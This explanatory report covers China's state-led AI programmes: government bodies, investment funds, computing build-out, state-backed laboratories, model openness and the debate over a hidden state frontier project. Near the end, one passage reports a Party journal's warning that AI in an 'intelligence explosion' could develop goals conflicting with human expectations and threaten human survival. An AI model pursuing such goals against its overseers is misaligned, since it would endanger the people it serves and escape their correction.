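# State-led AI programmes in China and whether a state-driven frontier effort would publish its results

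## What counts as state-led, and what a programme can publish

Developers in China and the United States build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) models. The Chinese government takes part by running research institutes, founding laboratories, buying shares in private companies, and setting the plans and rules under which those companies operate. Chinese developers have released many of their best models for anyone to download, whereas the leading American companies mostly keep theirs on their own servers.

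Observers disagree about whether an effort led by the Chinese state would be equally open. Some of the disagreement is about China, and some arises because people use terms loosely. They use "state-led" both for a government institute and for a private start-up with a public fund among its shareholders. They use "open" both for a model that anyone can download and for one that anyone can use through a website.

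### Models, compute and AGI

Most of the models at issue are large language models, which generate text and computer code and can operate other software. Developers train a model by using large amounts of data to adjust the very large number of values, called parameters, that it contains. The model's weights are the final values of these parameters. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

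A frontier model is among the most capable in the world at a given time. In its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that the best version of DeepSeek-V4 trailed the leading models in reasoning by about three to six months. Whether it counts as a frontier model depends on how many of the top models the term includes.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter for each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model, Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, but only 49 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The main stage of training therefore took roughly 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion operations, or about 10²⁵ FLOP. This estimate excludes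 later stages of training and all earlier experiments.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, a definition close to that in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Researchers have no agreed test for AGI, and a laboratory can pursue it without building a frontier model. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which began with state backing in 2020, openly pursues AGI but has chosen not to build very large language models, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

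### The government bodies involved

*Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, by the legal scholars Cheng and Lim (2025), traces how policy passes downwards. The Communist Party's senior leaders set the priorities. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns them into policies and targets, and coordinates the ministries and local governments that carry them out. Provinces and cities then add their own programmes, mostly subsidies, tax breaks and grants.

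Three bodies under the State Council matter most for the question of publication:

- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the economic planning agency. It was also one of seven bodies that issued China's 2023 rules on generative AI, alongside the internet regulator.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology, or science ministry, directs research policy and has designated leading AI companies, most of them private, as "national champions".
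- The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers the rules on exporting technology. With the science ministry it keeps the export catalogue, a list of technologies that companies may not send abroad, or may send only with a licence.

The five-year plan sits above the work of individual ministries. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of comments by specialists, describes the fifteenth plan as a central orienting document for Chinese policy through 2030. Such a plan indicates where money and official favour will go, but it does not specify what a particular company should build or whether the company should publish it.

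### Four degrees of state involvement

In a state-run project, a government owns, staffs and directs the effort, as the United States did when it built the first atomic bombs in the Manhattan Project. China has state-run AI projects, though the public ones are small by comparison. One is ScienceOne, a model for scientific research that can interpret data such as waveforms and spectra. Twelve institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research organisation, developed it together and presented it in July 2025, according to the Academy's *China Unveils the ScienceOne AI Model to Accelerate Scientific Research* (2025). The Academy launched version 2.0 a year later, according to Xinhua's *China Launches Upgraded ScienceOne Omni Scientific Foundation Model* (2026).

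The institutes built ScienceOne on open models that other Chinese developers had released. The download page for *S1-Base-32B*, one of the team's models, carries the tag of Qwen3, a model family from the private company Alibaba. S1-Base-32B has about 32 billion parameters, a fiftieth as many as DeepSeek's largest model. ScienceOne is thus organised by the state, but it depends on private work and is some way from the frontier.

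A state-backed laboratory, such as the prominent Shanghai AI Laboratory, is a research institute that central or local government founded or mainly funds. In February 2026 the Shanghai laboratory released Intern-S1-Pro, a scientific model with one trillion parameters, for anyone to download (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model*, 2026). In *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), the laboratory's own researchers place the model in the top tier of open models for general ability and ahead of closed models on specialised scientific tasks. The laboratory is much closer to the frontier than ScienceOne, and the state's role in its daily work is harder to see from outside.

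DeepSeek is now a private firm with state money. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 as an offshoot of a hedge fund, and it took no outside investment until 2026. Its first outside investors included the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which Fortune (2026) describes as one of the main vehicles for Beijing's AI ambitions. Other investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, and they received no votes. Only the state fund invested directly in the company and kept its voting rights, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

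More state money arrived in a second funding round. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reported in November 2026 that company registration records list the state-owned telecommunications companies China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors. They invested large sums for small stakes. The round's investors share a vehicle that owns 17.3 percent of DeepSeek, and China Mobile contributed about 7.7 percent of the vehicle's money, giving it an indirect stake of little more than 1 percent in the company.

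Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after a Shanghai AI conference, had already called DeepSeek "partially state-owned". The phrase is accurate but gives little information about who decides what the company publishes. Cheng and Lim found that the Chinese state usually holds minority stakes in AI firms and influences strategy through board seats and special classes of shares, while founders run the business day to day. They caution that public documents may not reveal every way the state influences a firm.

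Private firms steered by rules and plans have the loosest tie to the state. Alibaba is an imperfect example, since it also does business with government bodies. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, sums up the arrangement with an official slogan: "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show." The stage includes power stations, data centres and trained graduates. The state also guarantees demand for Chinese chips through procurement rules, tax breaks and informal guidance to data centres.

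The state can overrule such a firm without owning any of it. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the government can certainly stop companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means. Because it allowed the release of several strong models in 2026, he concludes that officials did not consider them an unacceptable risk. That is a fair inference if officials examined the models before release, but if nobody with authority looked closely, the releases show only that the government had not yet decided.

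A firm can move between these degrees, so the date of a release matters. DeepSeek published V4 in April 2026, before the state fund bought its stake, so V4 is evidence of how a private firm behaves under state rules. Only later models can show how DeepSeek behaves with a voting state shareholder, although Liang told investors he planned to keep building open-source models.

### Layers of disclosure

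Disclosure means making anything about a programme public. It comes in layers, and each gives outsiders something different. The table lists them, with DeepSeek-V4 as the example.

| Layer | What outsiders can do with it | DeepSeek-V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of the programme | Ask questions about it | Public |
| Test scores | Compare the model with others, if they trust the testing | Public, including tests on which it trails |
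| Paper on methods | Learn and copy the techniques | Public and detailed |
| Weights | Run, modify and examine the model on their own computers | Public |
| Code and training data | Retrain the model, or check what went into it | Data described only by broad category |
| Safety test results | Judge what harm the model could do | No safety chapter in the report's table of contents |
| Public use online | Use the model on the developer's terms | Available |

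Disclosure differs most sharply between methods and data. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the number of layers in each model, the learning rates and the batch sizes. It also describes sudden spikes in the model's error during training and two remedies that worked, though the company says it does not fully understand why. The paper gives far less detail about the training data. It describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens of mathematics, code, web pages, long documents and "other high-quality categories", but does not list the sources or proportions. A rival laboratory could copy much of the design from this account, but it could not rebuild the model or check whether the training data included test questions.

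*Open weights* means only that anyone can download a model's trained parameters. The developer of a *closed model* keeps the weights, even if millions of people use the model through a website. This matters because a company can shut down a website or block a user, but it cannot recall weights that people have already copied. *Open science* goes much further than open weights, by letting other researchers repeat the work. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of which models scientists choose, warns against "romanticizing" open weights as open science.

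*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen AI companies on 100 indicators, covering the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and its later use. Only one indicator is for open weights. Three of the most influential open developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba and the American company Meta, were less transparent overall by this measure than Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, which kept their flagship models closed. These seven companies form a middle group that averaged 36 points. The three open developers averaged only 30, which implies an average of about 40 for the other four.

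Part of the gap may reflect effort spent on the index. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba did so, which left the researchers to collect the information themselves. But Anthropic did not submit a report either. IBM and AI21 Labs, which also release weights, averaged 81, so a company can release its weights and also disclose much of the information the index measures.

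A programme's existence needs its own layer because a government can fund a programme without ever announcing it. A count of Chinese releases includes only models the public knows about, so it cannot show how many the state has kept secret.

A programme can also share its work only with a chosen audience. In December 2025 China launched an AI research agent on its national supercomputing network, which links more than 30 computing centres. The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system* (2026) reports that more than a thousand institutions across the country could use it. The organisers held a press conference about the system, so its existence was public, but access went to institutional users. Other programmes might show safety results only to a regulator, or give weights only to the armed forces.

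### The question and four answers

A Chinese state AI programme could be open about some parts of its work and not others. It could publish its test scores on the first day, its methods a year later and its weights never. The question is therefore which of these layers each kind of programme would disclose, when, and to whom. Timing matters because a developer may release each model only after building a better one, so that the programme looks open while its best model is always unreleased.

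Observers give four answers to whether a state-driven frontier effort in China would publish its results. Some hold that China has no state-run frontier project, so for now the question concerns only laboratories and firms with looser ties to the state. Others expect that such a project would be closed, because governments have usually kept their most important strategic technologies secret. A third group argues that state backing favours open release, because widely used Chinese models serve the state's economic and diplomatic aims. A fourth group thinks openness will last only while Chinese models are behind the leaders or too weak to do serious harm.

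## What the Chinese state funds and wants from AI

The Chinese government set its long-term goals for AI in July 2017, when the State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also set targets for the size of the core AI industry: 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025, and 1 trillion (roughly $150 billion at 2017 exchange rates) by 2030.

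The United States Studies Centre, an Australian institute, describes more recent Chinese policy as a continuation of the 2017 roadmap. The newer documents keep the goal of leading in AI, but they contain far more text about getting people and companies to use AI than about building the best model.

### AI Plus and the five-year plan

In August 2025 the State Council (2025) issued the main policy on adoption, its opinions on the "AI Plus" initiative. The opinions cover six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. By 2027 China is to integrate AI deeply into all six, and new kinds of smart devices and AI agents are to have a "penetration rate" above 70 percent, rising to 90 percent by 2030. By 2035 China is to become a fully "intelligent" economy and society.

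The percentages are less exact than they look because the opinions do not define penetration. Officials could count people, companies or devices, and a phone with a built-in assistant might qualify, so they could present almost any result in 2027 as a success.

According to CSET's translation, a more concrete companion policy for factories aims for the deep use of three to five general-purpose large models in manufacturing, together with specialised models for every industrial sector. This requires several competent models, but none has to be the best in the world.

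The 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, continues AI Plus. The *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) outlined the plan in October 2025, and the national parliament took up the detailed version the following March. The economist Martin Chorzempa, writing for DigiChina, counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, compared with six in the previous one.

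Most of the AI material is in three chapters, available in an English translation hosted by WKO, the Austrian chamber of commerce. Chapter 12 covers computing power, algorithms and data, chapter 13 covers the use of AI across the economy and government, and chapter 14 covers regulation and international cooperation. Frontier research also appears in a separate list of eight scientific priorities, with AI first, ahead of quantum technology and nuclear fusion. The AI entry includes chips, basic software, new model designs, interpretability research (working out how a model reaches its answers) and data security.

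Counting the tasks or sections on each topic gives a crude estimate of the balance between adoption and research. Of the 14 numbered tasks in AI Plus, six cover the fields listed above, one covers making models more capable, and seven cover data, computing, support for applications, open-source software, training people, finance and regulation, and security. In the five-year plan, one of the nine sections in chapters 12 to 14 is about model algorithms, and even that section treats practical applications as a main driver of better models. Spending may not follow the same balance, and neither AI Plus nor these three chapters gives a budget for any task.

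The plan briefly mentions general-purpose AI. It encourages "exploring pathways towards general AI" and lists a brain-inspired general intelligence system under brain science. Johanna Costigan, another DigiChina contributor, notes that the government's annual work report for 2026 did not mention AGI. Costigan adds that the Chinese term in the plan means "general-purpose" AI, which emphasizes the range of uses, while American definitions usually emphasize similarity to human intelligence.

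Ben Murphy of CSET notes in the same collection that the plan also promises leading companies more autonomy in state-funded technology projects. They are to choose the technical route, their partners and how to allocate spending. Murphy sees this as a response to an old problem, which is that an unusually large share of China's scientific breakthroughs happens in state universities and institutes that are poor at turning them into products. If officials keep the promise, a project can receive state money without a government scientist in charge.

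### Investment funds

Some of the money reaches AI companies through government guidance funds. Public bodies put in capital first, partly to attract other investors, and professional managers then buy shares in companies. Because the funds buy shares rather than give grants, the state hopes to get its money back.

The National AI Industry Investment Fund, the DeepSeek shareholder described earlier, dates from January 2025. Global Times' *China sets up 60 billion yuan investment fund to accelerate AI innovations* (2025) gives its size as 60.06 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), citing a commercial database of company records. Zhang (2025), writing for the business site TMTPost, traced almost all of the money to one investor, the third phase of the national chip fund (known as the Big Fund).

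That third phase began in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion). Fortune (2024) reported that the Ministry of Finance held the largest stake, alongside state-owned banks and investment firms linked to local governments. The 344 billion already includes the 60 billion, so adding the two figures would overstate state AI funding. Most of the rest is for the semiconductor industry as a whole, which makes much more than AI chips.

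Fortune (2026) reported in May that the chip fund was leading DeepSeek's first outside investment round, while accounts of the finished deal named the AI fund. The AI fund's capital comes from the chip fund, which explains the confusion and makes the two accounts closer than they look. The investment was also some way from the AI fund's original purpose. The Star's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025) had described the fund as a source of money for young ventures, whereas The Decoder put DeepSeek's valuation in the round at $50 billion.

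Three broader regional funds followed in December 2025, covering the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025) reported that all three had registered and could begin operating, each worth more than 50 billion yuan ($7.1 billion). They invest in technology generally, so the share that goes to AI will depend on what the managers buy.

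Cities run smaller programmes. Shanghai launched a corporate venture fund for AI in July 2025 with an initial 3 billion yuan ($418 million), according to China Daily's *Nation's AI industry hailed as economic growth driver* (2025). That month the city government also announced 600 million yuan of vouchers that companies can use to pay part of the cost of renting computing power. Unlike company shares, the vouchers give the city no vote and no claim on profits.

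Almost all of these figures for the funds are commitments. Investors promise a sum when a Chinese fund registers, and its managers usually collect the money over several years as they find companies to back. Registry figures are good evidence that a fund exists and of how large it might become, but not of how much it spent in a given year.

Funds of this kind tend to spread money across many companies. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that about 80,000 Chinese AI companies dissolved or deregistered within two years. ChinaTalk thinks this more likely shows industrial policy working as it did for solar panels and electric cars, where the state financed many new ventures. Some observers instead see a bubble about to burst.

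### Computing centres

The largest announced sums are for data centres. In June 2026 The Business Times' *China prepares two trillion yuan plan to fund nationwide AI build-out* (2026) reported that government agencies were drafting a plan for connected computing hubs across the country. Daily Tribune's *China plans $295B AI data center buildout* (2026) named the NDRC as one of the drafters and said the plan would cover five years. The information came from unnamed sources, who said most of the money would come from government debt and state investment funds, and the rest from bank loans and private capital. They said the discussions were at an early stage and the details could change.

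Seven weeks later, NDRC spokesperson Jiang Yi gave a figure twice as large. He forecast 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new direct investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). This official forecast covers investment from all sources, and Jiang said that computing relies mainly on enterprises. The 2 trillion yuan in the draft plan may be part of the 4 trillion, so adding them could count the same money twice. *China's Next Infrastructure Push Is Bigger — and More Complicated* (Zhao, 2026) explains that a still larger figure, 25 trillion yuan, covers six kinds of infrastructure, including water pipes and power grids.

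Official figures for finished capacity are also large. In June 2026 China had 2,185 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing", the official term for computing suited to AI, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). One EFLOPS is a quintillion (10¹⁸) operations per second. The total had risen 177 percent in a year, which implies about 790 EFLOPS in June 2025. The total measures what machines across the whole country could do at full speed, and includes private companies' data centres as well as cities'.

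Many of the machines are underused. The Star's *China sees glut of AI data centres* (2024) cited a government-affiliated research centre that put processor use on privately held servers below 5 percent. In November 2026 *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Communist Party's main training school, criticised local governments that had bought land and chips without finding out what customers needed. The newspaper also reported that equipment filled 71.4 percent of the rack space in the country's computing facilities in June, according to Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026). The two percentages measure different things, since a full rack can hold idle chips.

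*Study Times* also gave a reason why centres can sit idle while computing power is short. Companies linked to local governments had often bought mid-range or weaker chips, which cannot meet the demands of large models. Training a frontier model requires many powerful chips working closely together, so a frontier developer could use much less than the full 2,185 EFLOPS, which is spread over 31 provinces.

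Central planners are trying to get more use out of this equipment. In the DigiChina collection, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes a national network that would send work to underused data centres, along with tighter control over where local officials may build new ones. By September 2026 the network's marketplace had more than 10,000 business users. For the largest clusters, however, the five-year plan calls only for feasibility studies.

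State-owned telecommunications companies do much of the building. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that China Mobile is developing gigawatt-scale AI data-centre parks, each of which could draw about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces. The government also lowers costs for other builders. Charles Sun of Yale, again writing for DigiChina, cites reports that subsidies have cut electricity bills by up to half at some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. The Ministry of Finance has proposed that government buyers treat domestic products as 20 percent cheaper than their actual price when comparing bids. Adding up the funds' capital understates state support partly because it leaves out subsidies like these.

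### How much China spends, and how much of it is the state's

China's government publishes no single AI budget, so banks, rating agencies and research firms estimate the total. They mostly count capital expenditure, which covers long-lived assets such as buildings and chips but not salaries or electricity.

Bank of America's forecast for 2025, reported by Fintech News Hong Kong, is the only one here that counts the government separately. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025) gives an estimate from research led by Zhang Yu of Renmin University, covering the technology giants and the three big state telecoms firms. Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* reports figures from the rating agency Moody's. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026, is based on 13 companies, including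 telecoms operators. Goldman Sachs (2025) made a forecast for leading internet companies.

| Estimate | Year | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 2025 | 600–700 billion yuan ($84–98 billion) | AI capital spending in China, up to 400 billion yuan of it by government |
| China Banking News | 2025 | 490 billion yuan | AI investment by technology giants and three state telecoms firms |
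| Moody's | 2025 | $65 billion | All capital spending by leading technology companies |
| Moody's | 2026 | About $140 billion | The same |
| Rhodium Group | 2026 | 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) | AI capital spending by 13 companies |
| Goldman Sachs | 2026 | More than $70 billion | Investment by top internet companies |

The figures for company spending in 2025 are similar. *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026) reports that Rhodium expects spending to rise 103 percent in 2026, which implies a 2025 figure of about 460 billion yuan. That is close to Moody's $65 billion and a little below the 490 billion yuan in China Banking News. The three figures are not fully independent, since all probably draw on the same company accounts.

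The government figure is much less certain. If the government spent 400 billion of Bank of America's 600–700 billion yuan total, companies spent only 200–300 billion, far less than in the other estimates. This may be because the bank counted state-owned telecoms firms as government while the others counted them as companies. If the bank's total is right but companies spent 460 billion yuan, the government's share would be between a quarter and a third, compared with as much as two-thirds in the bank's own split. Nobody can narrow this range much without knowing how each estimate classifies state-owned firms.

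The 2026 forecasts also differ because companies changed their plans. Goldman Sachs made its estimate in late 2025. In May 2026, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported that ByteDance, the private company behind TikTok, was considering spending as much as $70 billion by itself. It would pay for most of this from its 2025 profit of about $50 billion. If ByteDance spends that much, it will account for about half of Rhodium's total.

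Companies have clearly spent some of the private money they promised. In February 2025 Alibaba announced 380 billion yuan of investment over three years. BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, reports that Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, up from 86 billion the year before. That is about a third of the promised sum in a third of the time, although the 126 billion includes some investment outside AI.

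Chinese spending is much smaller than American spending. Moody's expects six American companies to spend more than $785 billion in 2026, five to six times its figure for China. Rhodium similarly puts the Chinese build-out at 15 to 20 percent of the American level. The draft plan for computing hubs would not close the gap. Its 2 trillion yuan over five years, spread evenly, is about $59 billion a year. Even if all of it were added to Rhodium's $139 billion estimate for China, the sum would be about a quarter of the American total.

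The gap looks wider still in money raised from investors. *China's Resolve in the AI Race* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm BMI that private-sector AI investment in the United States is about 23 times China's. The Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* reports that Chinese AI start-ups raised more than 110 billion yuan ($16.2 billion) in the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together raised about $172 billion. The two totals come from databases with different methods, but no plausible correction would remove a tenfold difference. Fundraising totals understate China's strength, because ByteDance and Alibaba pay for their models largely from their own businesses.

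Chinese developers earn little from the models themselves. Rhodium estimates the annual recurring revenue of all Chinese AI models at about $10.7 billion. Huxiu's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见* (2026), a commentary on the Rhodium report, puts DeepSeek's share at about $0.5 billion, compared with $65 billion for Anthropic. Alibaba can give models away and sell the cloud computing to run them, and DeepSeek has been funded by the profits of its founder's hedge fund. Laboratories without such backing have to find investors. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, expects finance to hold China back more than chip shortages in the long run. If he is right, state funds and state-owned telecoms firms will gain influence over the independent laboratories even if their budgets stay modest by American standards.

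### The state-backed laboratories

Laboratory budgets are the least visible part of the programme. The estimates above leave out research salaries, and a laboratory may receive money from a city, a ministry and several companies at once. The models and computers the laboratories have built give a better idea of their size.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence opened in 2018 with backing from the science ministry and the Beijing city government, and with Peking University, Tsinghua University and companies including Baidu as partners. Its job is to do basic research and build shared tools for other developers. In 2021 it presented Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters. That is more than DeepSeek-V4 Pro has, but parameter counts are a poor way to compare the abilities of models built five years apart. Tang Jie, who led the Wu Dao project, also helped start Zhipu AI, now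 one of China's leading private developers. The academy has influenced frontier AI partly through people who left to build companies.

Peng Cheng Laboratory, in the southern city of Shenzhen, also dates from 2018. Guangdong province and the city founded it to work on communications networks, computing and AI. It focuses more on hardware than the other three main laboratories do, and runs a large AI computer, Cloud Brain II, built with the telecommunications company Huawei. In 2021 researchers from Huawei, the laboratory and Peking University trained PanGu-α, a Chinese language model with up to 200 billion parameters, on 2,048 Huawei chips. This was early evidence that Chinese chips could train a large model, and the state has paid to promote such chips ever since.

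The Shanghai AI Laboratory followed in 2020. The city government is its main backer, and several universities are partners. It has the broadest mandate of the group, from general language models to scientific ones, and its Intern-S1-Pro model makes it the group's strongest model builder today.

Also in 2020, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence began work under Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. It too has support from the city and the science ministry. Zhu wants systems that learn from little data by understanding cause and effect and human values, rather than very large language models. In 2024 the institute presented a virtual child, Tong Tong, to demonstrate this approach.

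Local governments are prominent in all four cases. Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong each wanted their own laboratory, so China has several medium-sized centres with different research programmes. If the central government wanted one large effort, it would have to merge them, or choose one and move people and chips to it.

### Military-civil fusion and what the army buys

Military-civil fusion is the policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between civilian and military bodies. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in the mid-2010s and became head of a new central commission to direct it in 2017. That year's AI plan made fusion in AI one of its main tasks. The policy opens military contracts to private companies, encourages universities to take on defence research, and supports common technical standards, so that the army can use commercial products.

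Purchase notices suggest that the Chinese army has to advertise for what it wants and pay for it, although foreign descriptions sometimes imply that it can take whatever a Chinese company invents. In CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy examined tens of thousands of Chinese military purchasing records from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI equipment. The army was buying tools for analysing intelligence, predicting equipment breakdowns, conducting information warfare, and helping unmanned vehicles navigate and recognise targets. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010.

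The researchers estimated that the armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. This is best read as a rough lower bound for that period, because public notices leave out classified purchases, and the estimate is now more than five years old. It also depends on what counts as AI, since a drone with image-recognition software could be counted at the price of the software or of the whole aircraft.

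A later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), examined nearly 3,000 award notices for AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes with long military ties were still the leading individual suppliers. But newer private firms and civilian universities also won a substantial number of contracts, which suggests that military-civil fusion has widened the military's choice of suppliers without displacing the old ones.

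The army can also use commercial models without hiring the developer. In October 2025 Reuters reported on a dozen army tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek's models and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Both have open weights, so a military contractor can adapt either without the developer taking part or knowing.

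## Whether a state-run frontier project exists, and how a hidden one would show

The Chinese government has not announced a single national project to build AGI or a frontier model. But some analysts believe that AGI is among the Communist Party's highest priorities and that the state is already organising laboratories and companies to reach it. Others think China's leaders mainly want useful AI throughout the economy and see no sign of a central push for AGI.

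### The case that AGI is a Party priority

Matthew Johnson argued in October 2025, in Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, that the pursuit of AGI is "a top-priority project" in the Party's technology planning. His evidence is a series of documents and speeches covering eight years:

- The 2017 AI plan listed the mathematics and theory of "general" AI among its research goals.
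- In October 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership body, that AI was a strategic lever in global competition, and urged scientists to explore its uncharted areas.
- In May 2023 the city of Beijing adopted measures to pool computing power, fund research on large models and explore new paths to AGI. Anhui province had its own three-year plan for general AI.
- In 2024 an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up a centre for AGI software.
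- In April 2025 Shanghai started a programme covering five branches of AGI research, and Xi told the Politburo that China must win the advantage in AI.
- In August 2025 the State Council issued AI Plus, which Johnson considers the point at which targets linked to AGI became part of national planning.

Johnson also responds to the objection that much of Chinese policy is about adoption, arguing that adoption and frontier research support each other. Practical uses bring in money and political support, while research brings new abilities. On this view, a policy about factories is part of the pursuit of AGI. The argument is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to test because almost any AI policy would count as evidence for it.

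The local documents are Johnson's clearest evidence, because they use the term AGI openly. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes another local example, a platform for "autonomously controllable AGI" that Huawei, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a development zone in Wuhan announced in 2021. The platform trains AI agents through interaction with their surroundings, and its backers plan to extend it nationwide.

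The evidence from the central government is weaker. Johnson concedes that Xi's 2018 speech did not use the term AGI, and none of the passages he quotes from AI Plus uses it either. In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT launched, the Politburo called for the development of "general artificial intelligence", which ChinaTalk describes as the first time China's top leaders used the term. That document would support Johnson's case better, but he leaves it out.

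Even if Johnson is right about what the Party wants, the government may not be running a frontier project. The Jamestown Foundation article calls Song-Chun Zhu's Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence a flagship of the state's pursuit of AGI, but that institute has chosen not to build very large language models. The article names no state laboratory building a frontier model and gives no budget for one. In its account, the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance are expected to turn breakthroughs into products. This arrangement is a strongly steered private industry rather than a Manhattan Project.

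### The case that there is no central project

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reached the opposite conclusion in The Wire China in September 2025. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers thought current methods were a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They also wrote that the top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and that there were "no signs" of a major investment in a project like the Manhattan Project. They pointed to a 2025 law that promised private companies stronger rights. It would be odd for a government to promise this if it were about to take over those companies' most important work.

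ChinaTalk had presented the same dispute earlier that year as a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic". The Believer's best recent evidence came from Gao Wen, the head of Peng Cheng Laboratory, who once briefed Xi on AI. In February 2025 Gao wrote in People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI. The Believer also cited a promise by the state-owned Bank of China to provide 1 trillion yuan to the AI industry over five years.

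The Skeptic replied by examining what officials did after each announcement. A few months after the 2023 Politburo meeting, a People's Daily article made clear that the Politburo's term meant general-purpose rather than specialised AI. The industry ministry then offered funding for AGI, but it described projects with data centres of only 1,024 chips and grouped AGI with humanoid robots and the metaverse. An earlier national AI "megaproject" had spent about $300 million on dozens of small research projects. The Bank of China's money was for the whole industry, including robotics, new materials and low-altitude aircraft.

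ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, and the public record supports that judgment. That record consists of speeches, funding calls and bank programmes. It is strong evidence against a large project that the government was willing to announce, but much weaker evidence against a secret one, for which the industry ministry would not publicly invite applications.

Kyle Chan, who wrote the Brookings essay on China's multiple AI races, gave the most recent full statement of this view to a US congressional committee in April 2026. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) said that Chinese policymakers are pursuing a general-purpose technology that will improve many industries, not AGI. He did describe one "Manhattan Project-like program", but its aim is a self-sufficient semiconductor supply chain, with Huawei coordinating chip factories and equipment makers.

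The chip programme is compatible with both sides of the dispute. It shows that the Chinese state can concentrate money and people on one technical goal and has chosen to do this for chips. But a government that wanted its own frontier model would also have to solve the chip shortage first.

### What changed in 2026

ChinaTalk's debate ended by saying that its authors would change their minds if the government or major investors began to centralise resources radically while changing their tone in public.

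In April 2026 the American company Anthropic gave more than 40 organisations access to Mythos, a model that can find weaknesses in software without human help, so that they could strengthen their defences. None of the organisations was Chinese. Shen (2026) reports in *Mutually assured disruption?* that in June Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said that China needed its own version as a deterrent.

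The article's headline attributes the call for a state project to China, but it came from one businessman, Zhou, whose company sells cybersecurity products and would gain from more spending on them. If anything, his call is slight evidence against an existing state project, since someone close to the security industry was still asking for one. But he might not have known about an existing project.

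A more authoritative statement came in November 2026 from *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), it warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. This makes it harder to argue that nobody senior in the Party takes very powerful AI seriously. However, the warning does not show that the Party plans to build such AI, and some readers took the essay as the journal's own opinion.

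There is less sign of centralisation. The state now has a vote in DeepSeek and is planning connected computing hubs, but separate companies still build the leading models. In June Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu (Z.ai), predicted that China would have a model equal to Mythos by the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Semafor's *China’s AI ecosystem gears up to challenge US* (2026) reported in August that ByteDance was developing a rival to Mythos. If either private company succeeds, the state could buy or demand access to its model without building one itself.

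The laboratories do talk about AGI, though often in modest terms. According to Asia Society, visitors to the Shanghai conference in July found that the laboratories usually meant AI "smart enough to do human work" and regarded it as one long-term goal among several. Public evidence up to December 2026 shows that AGI has a place in Chinese policy and that several companies are pursuing it, but not that the government owns and directs a frontier project.

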